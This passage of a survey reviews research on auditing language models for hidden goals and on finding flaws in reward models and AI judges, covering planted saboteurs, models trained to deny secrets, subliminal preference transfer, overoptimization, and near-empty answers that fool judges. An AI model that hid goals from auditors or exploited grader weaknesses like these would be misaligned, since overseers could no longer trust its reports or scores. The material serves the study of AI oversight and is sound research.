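This scoring counts hits but not false alarms, since nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows how common false alarms can be. An auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk, and had to describe a hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When the answers came from direct questions, it correctly found none in only 8% of trials, and it usually invented a goal of maximising user engagement. Suppose half of all models have a hidden goal and the auditor always reports one when it exists. If it also reports one in 92% of the other models, its report raises the probability of a hidden goal from 50% to only 52%. Under two other prompts, the auditor correctly found no quirk about half the time.

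Some audits raise no false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent worked together to examine five models. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

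### Preferences hidden in number sequences

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated training data. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student may start naming cats as its favourite animal.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the preference from the numbers. The teacher's instruction was a system prompt, a text that developers place before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The researchers searched for the system prompt, s, that would make the original model most likely to produce the teacher's answers, by minimising

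L(s) = average of −ln P(y | x, s),

where x is a request to continue a sequence and y is the teacher's answer. With unlimited, unfiltered data, this loss splits into two parts. One part is the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which is the same for every s. The other measures how far the probabilities under s differ from those under the teacher's prompt, and is never below zero. It reaches zero when s is the teacher's prompt, so no other prompt can fit the data better.

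Finding that prompt is hard because the number of possible texts is enormous. The researchers' method, SALVE, first optimises a "soft prompt", 128 vectors that take the place of words and can be adjusted smoothly using gradients. It then has the same model put the soft prompt into words. The result is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 64 possible continuations, measures L for each on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

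The researchers ran SALVE five times for each of four animals, and 18 of the 20 resulting prompts named the right animal. When they gave these prompts to the model, it named that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 4% with no prompt and 98% with the teacher's own prompt. Seven other search methods, run 20 times each, never produced a prompt that named the animal. The table compares SALVE with a gradient-guided search over tokens.

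| System prompt | Loss on unseen data | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | |
| Found by gradient-guided search | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by the same search with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | |

The gradient-guided search's prompts fitted unseen data better than no prompt, so the search did find something real. But the prompts were gibberish, and penalising gibberish removed most of the improvement. The crucial step seems to be having the model put the soft prompt into words. LARGO, an earlier method that also does this, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, and SALVE still succeeded in 18 when its sentence-by-sentence search was replaced with just picking the best sample.

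Two controls make the result more convincing. On data that openly reflected the teacher's instruction, several of the failed methods recovered related prompts, so they were capable of working. The second control was part of another experiment, in which the researchers selected 25,000 pairs of answers from a public collection to encourage either flattery or malice. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three runs of SALVE produced a prompt from which an auditor could identify the trait. When the researchers chose pairs at random as a control, the auditor's success rate was near zero. The recovered prompts can still contain invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in one prompt about flattery.

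SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had hardly changed the student's preferences. It uses the original model and the training data, and never examines the trained student. A recovered prompt is therefore evidence about the teacher and a warning of what the data might do, but it does not establish that a given student has the preference. Two changes to the training, one of which was adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, made students acquire preferences they had not picked up before.

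Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, audited the trained student itself. They planted a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, and chose a stage of training at which the student expressed it on the relevant topic but almost never elsewhere. Petri, with instructions adapted to look for such biases, identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. They then attached a small trainable component to the original model and trained it to imitate the student. The component was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly copied the largest consistent one. When Petri audited the original model with this component attached, it identified the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 100%.

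Larger components learned the Fanta preference just as well, but Petri's success stayed at 47%. The researchers attribute this to the larger components also copying the many small changes that had kept the preference out of unrelated conversations. The method needs a copy of the model from before the suspect training. Because it amplifies a preference to reveal it, the amplified model cannot show how strong the preference originally was, which a level 4 claim would require.

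### Hidden facts are easier to check

A model can also hide a fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an encoded instruction, and the third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret.

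The two most effective techniques were having the target continue a reply from a chosen opening and having it write the user's message. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender, although a blind guess at gender would be right half the time. They mostly failed on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed. Tools for reading the model's internal signals helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer a direct question without using the secret, which leaves little trace of it to read. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the models before training. Those readings helped the auditor only with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

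In *AuditBench*, by contrast, supplying the opening of a reply one input at a time was no better than ordinary chat. The comparison is imperfect because the *AuditBench* models had been trained specifically to resist this technique, but their auditor also had a harder task. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for, and each secret was a short answer that a single leak could reveal. A preference is a pattern across many choices, so the auditor has to think of the right comparison before it shows, and the model may never have produced a description of it.

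A leaked statement is also weaker evidence about a preference than about a fact. If a leaked statement gives a model's secret word as "gold", the auditor can check whether the model's hints point to gold. But a statement that the model secretly wants users to depend on it may be false, like the admissions that the honesty tool produced in AuditBench, so the auditor still has to test what the model does when users could manage without it.

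### Whether planted preferences are too easy to find

Ordinary training spreads a preference's causes across a huge amount of data, while experimenters usually plant one with brief, narrow training. Critics suspect that this leaves traces in the model that ordinary training would not. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk in small models using seven training methods, adjusted so that all the models showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily an auditor found the quirk would then come from the training method.

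The way a quirk was planted made a large difference to how easily it was found. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's normal training, which often made it among the hardest to find. They also hid quirks by training a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. A language model trained to interpret another model's internal signals identified the quirk in 41.1% of trials on directly trained models but only 16.3% on these second-hand ones. Direct training may be easier to detect because it uses examples written in an unnatural style, which are absent from the second-hand models' training data.

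Diluting the training data with unrelated text did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with the same tool, the quirk became harder to find in two, easier in two and stayed about the same in four. The order of the training data also made little difference, so the gaps between methods were probably not due to chance. But these models had only about a billion parameters, and all four tools examined their internals, so we can infer little from the exact figures about questioning a large model.

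Crude training can also hide a preference by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in models that answer medical questions. Auditors did better when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. Models with the race bias revealed more about it when they had kept more medical skill, but models with the gender bias revealed less about it when they had kept more conversational skill. Greater realism therefore does not consistently raise or lower detection rates.

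To make planted models more realistic, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on single examples to imitate. They also recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained).

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while moving the model's other behaviour closer to the original. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the test.

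The dependence on training matters most when an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing. The earlier example started from a 50% chance that the preference existed. A failed search would lower that chance to about 30% at the 58.0% success rate of AuditBench's best tool, but only to about 44% at the 22.2% average for the benchmark's hardest group. Nobody knows which group natural preferences resemble, or whether they are harder to find than either.

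The most direct reply to the critics is to take a method that works on planted behaviours and try it on natural ones. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model should need less training to show a behaviour it already has. They train the target on open examples of a behaviour while allowing only a fraction p of the trainable weights to change, and calculate

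R = (behaviour after training the fraction p) / (behaviour after training all of them).

A high R at a small p suggests that the behaviour was already there. The method distinguished five models with planted preferences from matched controls, and seven AuditBench models from the model the researchers built them from.

Kane and colleagues then tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress during long conversations, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes falsely claims to have run code. For Qwen, with p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had failed to find. Gemma likewise needed fewer trainable weights to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds.

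This is good evidence that success on planted behaviours can carry over to natural ones, although some of the gap may be because some behaviours are easier to learn. Both natural behaviours were also already known. The method needs examples of a behaviour to start, so an auditor can use it to test for a suspected behaviour but not to discover unsuspected ones.

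## Searches against reward models and judges

Reward models are convenient targets for a search because they can score any answer, and the same answer always gets the same score. Mistakes in their scores can also spread to the chat models that developers train with them. Nobody planted the preferences in the models below, so researchers have no list of known preferences to compare their findings against and must check each finding in other ways.

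### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they did not have to choose candidates. Ten open reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary, including word fragments, computer code, emoji and blank space. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000. Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and the tenth was the leading model of its small size.

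The top result of this search cannot be due to chance, because the search covers every candidate and the scores contain no sampling noise. It is less clear how much we can learn from a single word's score about how a model grades ordinary answers, which often run to several paragraphs.

Similar models gave very different rankings. One small Gemma-based model put "LOVE" first and gave high scores to "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first, followed closely by "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code. The researchers suspect that one model's training put more weight on avoiding harm and the other's on being helpful, but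 developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to check.

The rankings of any two of the ten models were positively correlated, some much more strongly than others. Models with similar positions on the leaderboard tended to agree. The language model that each reward model started from also affected how closely the rankings agreed, even after the researchers accounted for leaderboard position. Christian and colleagues followed up this result in their 2026 study of inherited biases.

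The researchers then asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder" and evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible". If a reward model ranked everything on a single scale from bad to good, its ranking for "worst" would be the reverse of its ranking for "best". The score therefore seems to reflect both how good the thing is and how acceptable the word is as an answer.

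The question's wording also affected which words a model distinguished most finely. When the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more sharply than they separated degrees of negativity. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues point out that human raters usually pick the better of two answers, not the worse, and suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers from terrible ones. The even split among models on the "worst" question gives that idea only modest support.

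Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis after allowing for each word's emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten models significantly favoured common words.

| Question asks for | Before allowing for tone | After allowing for tone |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
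| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Tone explains most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst". The researchers think the remaining preference may be left over from pretraining, when a language model learns to give common words a high probability.

The most troubling low scores went to words for groups of people. Terms for Black people or gay people were among the lowest-ranked answers to the "greatest" question in both models described above. Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between over 7,000 items. "Black people" ranked about 200th in the human data and about 6,600th on average in the reward models.

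These scores may reflect a penalty for mentioning the groups rather than a judgment that the groups are bad. If the models rated the groups as bad, the groups' names should score well as answers to the "worst" question. But when the researchers searched for answers of two or three tokens in the small Gemma model, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" questions, which fits a penalty better. Such a penalty could arise if group names appear unusually often in answers that raters rejected as unsafe, and the same error has occurred in hate-speech detectors. It could still do harm, since a chat model trained on these scores might learn to avoid mentioning those groups at all.

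The researchers measured overall agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. If there are no ties, a reward model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models did so for about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. People ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

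The human ranking is an imperfect standard because the website's users are not a representative sample, saw pictures alongside the names, and were not asked which thing was the greatest ever. These differences may explain part of the gap between people and models, but they cannot explain why the models disagree with one another, because every model got the same question.

Testing every two-token answer would mean scoring about 65 billion answers for a Gemma-based model, so Christian and colleagues switched to a gradient-guided search for longer answers. The small Gemma model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6 alone but 9.0 with the asterisks that chat models use to mark bold text. The best long answers were ungrammatical mixtures of praise, asterisks and remarks that the question is subjective. A chat model is unlikely to write such text, but the preference for bold text may be more general, since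 it also appeared when a different reward model graded ordinary answers.

### A search that proposes its own explanations

That other model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Wang and colleagues examined it for *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They looked for features that raise an answer's score even though a sensible reader would think they make the answer worse. A language model, called the rewriter, makes counterfactual pairs by editing each answer so that one version has feature A and the other lacks it. The researchers then calculate two numbers:

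R(A) = average of (reward score with A − reward score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge model picks the version with A, counting ties as half.

Wang and colleagues call A a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. Their judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human readers. They ran the search separately on 20 topics, ranging from Python debugging to conspiracy theories:

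1. Six open language models answered prompts on the topic, and Skywork scored the answers. Another language model read the scored answers and suggested features that might explain the scores. The researchers did not tell it that they were looking for biases. They also reversed the scores and asked it to describe the low-scoring answers, which encouraged it to look for faults. After merging similar suggestions, they kept 64.
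2. A rewriter made counterfactual pairs for each candidate on 16 or 32 prompts, and the researchers calculated R(A) and J(A).
3. They dropped the candidates that did worst on either number. From the rest, they kept the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both numbers.
4. A language model wrote four variations of each survivor, and the second and third steps began again. By the end, the search had tested 320 candidates per topic and kept ten.
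5. The researchers retested these ten on held-out prompts, using rewriters from three companies. They multiplied each p-value by the number of candidates to correct for multiple comparisons. They then removed duplicates and anything that did not look undesirable to a person.

The strangest result came from questions about politicians and political events. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led the search to include typos among its candidates. The table shows one line of candidates across the generations. Its third column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert R(A) into a choice probability for a pair whose scores differ by the average amount.

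| Candidate feature | R(A) | Chance that the reward model favours the version with A | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 40% | 0.06 |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 32% | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 71% | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 60% | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two features, but the judge almost never chose answers that had them. J(A) can't go below zero, so another candidate could beat "repeated words" only by matching its zero and having a higher R(A). "Repeated words" therefore stayed in the search long enough to produce a variation about spacing, which the reward model rewarded. The last step halved R(A) but also led the judge to reject the feature almost every time, and neither spacing candidate beats the other on both numbers. Each row comes from a small batch of prompts, so noise may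 account for some of the changes. Still, a search that kept only candidates with a positive R(A) would have dropped this series of candidates at the start.

The researchers tested the 17 final candidates, which came from seven topics, on a new set of prompts. They ran a separate test for each of the three rewriters, doubled the middle p-value, multiplied it by 17, and required the result to be below 0.01. At least two rewriters therefore had to give a p-value below about 0.0003. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. All 17 had already passed one held-out test, so the seven failures show how much a conclusion can depend on the threshold researchers choose.

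Some of these preferences depended on the topic. The reward model favoured triple spacing on most, but not all, topics that called for conversational prose. In a separate check of seven kinds of formatting, bold text was the only kind it favoured across a broad mix of prompts, though it also favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides. The claim that Skywork favours lists holds for how-to guides but not in general, so it would not reach level 3 (the effect holds in new contexts).

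The most worrying result came from questions about plausible events that never happened. The search suggested that Skywork favours adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. For example, one original answer was a statement that the model could not provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the edited version added a denial from an invented editor. The researchers then wrote a broader feature by hand: specific false details that are not obviously wrong. Its R(A) was 2.52, which corresponds to a 93% chance that Skywork favours the version with the invented details, whereas the judge chose that version only 15.6% of the time.

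Wang and colleagues suggest that such scores may help explain why training on human feedback can make chat models more convincing without making them more accurate. But a chat model may not learn every bias in its grader. If it never writes triple-spaced text, for example, training can't reward it for doing so. For this reason, other researchers try to recover objectives from checkpoints saved during training.

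The researchers injected their own biases to estimate what their search might miss. They added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer opened with a word such as "Sure", used section headers or contained a list. A second copy of the reward model served as the judge, and they subtracted the same amount from its score for those answers. They also added random noise to both scores, then checked whether the first step of the search proposed the feature they had rewarded.

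It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But scores that noisy contain little information, so the language model may have been guessing features that are common in chat answers. The test also covered only the first step, with ten trials per condition.

The search's success depended heavily on how often the feature appeared in the sampled answers. The search did best when some answers had the feature and others did not, and it could not directly propose a feature that no answer had. Mutation partly made up for this. Five of the 17 final candidates, including triple spacing, appeared in 0.0% of sampled answers, so the search probably reached them by varying other candidates.

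### Other ways to test an explanation

Wang and colleagues look for features that affect many answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead explains why a reward model scored one particular answer above another. It trains a language model to propose reasons, then tests each reason with two edits. A rewriter adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The language model then trains on these results, with reasons that passed both tests as good examples and the rest as bad ones.

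Testing a feature by both adding and removing it guards against a common error, which is crediting the feature with a score change caused by the rewriting itself. Suppose the feature is worth e points and any rewriting changes the score by c points, perhaps because the rewriter tidies the grammar. Adding the feature changes the score by e + c, and removing it changes the score by −e + c. Adding raises the score and removing lowers it only if e is greater than the size of c. If a feature passes both tests, rewriting alone therefore can't explain the results, as long as c is the same in both directions.

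On 300 new pairs of answers graded by the reward model FsfairX, the best version of the explainer gave reasons that passed both tests 48.4% of the time. The figure was 32.3% before the explainer trained on the test results, and 35.6% for GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model that wrote its first training examples. The tests are lenient, because a score change of any size in the right direction counts. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests.

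He and colleagues used the explanations to repair reward models. They identified features such as padding, polished wording and unnecessary repetition of the user's details, and added them to answers that people had rejected. They then trained the reward models to keep scoring those answers below the better ones. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks.

| Reward model | Original | After training on ordinary comparisons | After targeted training |
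|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The middle column is a control with the same amount of extra data but without the discovered features. The extra data alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in every row. The explanations helped, but much less than a reader would conclude from the final column alone.

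*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each candidate feature as a line of code that returns true or false, because a written description such as "polished wording" leaves room for disagreement about which answers fit it. The method runs the code on thousands of examples and keeps features that are statistically linked to a label, if the link also appears in held-out data. To test whether a classifier uses a feature, it has a language model edit that feature out of the text and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. The code confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks that the edit preserved the meaning.

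The main tests used two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten features passed the statistical stage, including negative words in the second sentence, which often accompany contradictions. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. For one feature, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when it was present, yet neither model relied on it. A strong pattern in the training data therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a model has learned to use it.

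Ravuru and Srivastava also tested models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Many words predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the review's sentiment hardly changed the predictions. The models seemed to respond to the sentiment rather than to any particular word.

The researchers applied only the method's statistical stages to RewardBench 2, a collection of answers used to test reward models. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning that the odds of one label were 161 times higher when an answer contained such a refusal. A reward model could use this pattern as a shortcut, but the researchers did not test any reward models to see whether they do. The method also cannot express every feature, because features must be written as code, which is easy for triple spacing but hard for "believable false details".

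In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) studied judge models without editing any text. They collected the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the difference between each pair's embeddings into 32 features. A language model described each feature from its five strongest examples. The descriptions of 18 features also fitted new examples.

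To see whether a feature went with winning, they fitted the formula

P(an answer wins) = σ(α + βD + γL),

where D is 1 if the feature points towards that answer and 0 if it points towards the other, and L is the standardised difference in length. The fitted numbers α, β and γ set the baseline and the weights of the feature and of length. The researchers report how much the predicted chance of winning changes when D goes from 0 to 1. This prevents a feature from getting credit just for making answers longer, but it does not establish causation. If concrete answers also tend to be more accurate, for instance, accuracy could be what the judges reward.

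Even so, the method found differences that nobody had specified in advance. All three judges tended to prefer answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and accepting uncertainty. When judging answers to legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured formal procedures over self-help measures much more than Reddit users did. It agreed with them on only about 30% of pairs from Reddit, below the 50% expected by chance.

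Even together, the 32 features left much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. They predicted the verdicts with scores between 0.61 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Methods trained directly on the verdicts scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but produced at most six features with a reliable description. A list of readable preferences may therefore be accurate and still cover only a small part of what a judge responds to.

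### Edits that change more than one feature

Most of these studies depend on edits that change only one thing, which language models are not good at making. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening letter affected a reward model's scores. That effect should be close to zero.

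One misspelled review beginning with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them correctly showed that the opening vowel had no effect.

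Rewriting twice works if the unintended changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own effect. When the researchers applied the method to leading reward models, they found a considerably smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers had shown. Some of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore come from the way people measured it.

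Wang and colleagues' tests are open to the same problem. Their method calls for rewriting both versions of each answer, but to save money they used the original as the version without the feature, assuming that few originals had it. If their rewriters also improved the answers in other ways, R(A) would be too high, and using three rewriters would not help if all three made the same improvements.

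Several details suggest that this error was small. The rewriters had instructions not to correct mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rated most edits as close to minimal, although it was one of the three rewriters, so it was partly grading its own work. Skywork favoured only one of the seven formatting changes across the broad mix of prompts, which would be surprising if rewriting alone raised the score. Triple spacing is particularly hard to explain as accidental tidying.

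Other edits change two things because the features are hard to separate. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any background. The lower-scoring response was confused and half-conceded that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised its score by 2.7 points, but it also made the response much more accurate. In the higher-scoring response, which was correct throughout, moving the denial from the start to the end lowered the score by 1.3 points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of directness. Rewriting twice would not solve this problem, because adding the feature is what improves accuracy, and that violates the first assumption.

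### A judge model in place of people

Wedgwood and colleagues compared three judge models with people, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in Wang and colleagues' search. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human choice on 68% of pairs and with the other two judges on about 82%. Some disagreement with people is inevitable, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers and people disagree with one another about the rest. But the higher agreement among the judges suggests that they share some preferences that people do not have. Adding a second judge model would therefore not fully correct the first.

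These shared leanings limit what the search can find. If the reward model and the judge both like a feature that people dislike, J(A) will be above 0.5, and the search will discard the candidate. The manual check at the end can remove false alarms but cannot recover a discarded bias. He and colleagues filtered candidates using human choices, keeping a feature as a possible bias only if it came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human choice. That avoids the problem of shared leanings, but they looked at only 50 pairs per reward model.

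The judge's choice also depends on the order of the answers. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61% of the time, although the order was random. If the edited answer always came first, a similar tendency would produce a J(A) of about 0.39 for a feature that made no difference. With a random order, it would push J(A) towards 0.5 and hide real dislikes. The J(A) of 0.16 for invented details is well below 0.39, but a result just below 0.5 could come from either a real dislike or the order of the answers.

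Some of the 17 final candidates are also debatable. One is suggesting that a user distressed about a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, and another is briefly explaining technical terms in brackets. Many readers might welcome either. For features like these, a positive R(A) and a low J(A) mean that two models disagree, and only human ratings could settle which is closer to what people want.

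### Descriptions that are too narrow

A search can find a real effect but describe it too narrowly. The automatic search found that Skywork favoured unsourced quotations from officials, but the hand-written test showed that it also favoured other invented details. Training the reward model to ignore fake quotations might therefore leave the broader preference in place. The same may be true of spacing, since "extra spacing" had a larger effect than "triple spaces", although the two figures came from different batches of prompts.

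Mutation can make this worse. The search favors candidates that the judge penalizes heavily, and the easiest way to find one may be to exaggerate a milder preference. Researchers can check for this by testing several descriptions of different breadth on the same prompts. They should include some that would have no effect if the proposed rule were right.

Skywork may give higher scores to specific answers than to vague ones, whether or not the details are true, so even "invented details" may be too narrow a description of what it rewards. It cannot look up whether an event happened, and many of the original answers to these questions contained little more than a statement that the event could not be verified. Researchers could test this with questions about real events, using pairs of answers that are equally specific but differ in whether the details are correct. If Skywork scored both versions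 the same, false details would be scoring well only because they are specific.

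## What training runs discover about their graders

Reinforcement learning also explores a grader's decision rule, although developers use it to improve a model, not to audit the grader. Over hundreds of rounds, the model being trained (the policy) shifts towards whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not the designers meant to reward it.

In a deliberate audit, like the search against Skywork, researchers can test any answer they think of. A training run tests only what the policy actually writes, so it finds flaws that the policy can easily trigger and that earn reward. Suppose a grader accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only once in 100,000 tries. Over 100,000 tries, that kind of answer earns about one reward. Another kind, which the grader accepts only 30% of the time but the policy writes once in 100 tries, earns about 300. Training will probably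 find the second flaw but may never find the first.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy gets higher scores from an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling (generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest), and tracked the gold score.

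They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one:

KL = average of ln(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)),

taken over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9. With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

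R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

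Proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores and were harder to exploit. A larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping early.

The fall in the gold score shows that the proxies made errors other than normally distributed noise, such as greatly overrating some unusual answers. If such noise were the only error, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly.

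*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons. Training without a separate reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit in a simplified setting where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

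gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the largest KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, so a policy cannot use the data to pick anything better than the best of those answers, whose quality rises only slowly as M grows.

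The same general form fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It implies that KL should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units. Optimising beyond that gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

These experiments show that policies find errors in their graders, but don't identify those errors. The experiments also miss any error that the gold model shares with the proxy.

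### Near-empty answers that earn full marks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, identified one such error after a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many announced a solution without giving one. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, could see the question and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched. Yet it kept marking these announcements as correct.

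The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers on five collections of questions. The answers included a blank space, single punctuation marks, and openers in several languages. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average over all ten answers | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
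| Omni-Judge, a specialised grader | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained to resist such answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A check on ordinary answers would have missed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on those (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Training probably exposed the flaw because many normal answers begin with such an opener, so the policy only had to stop early.

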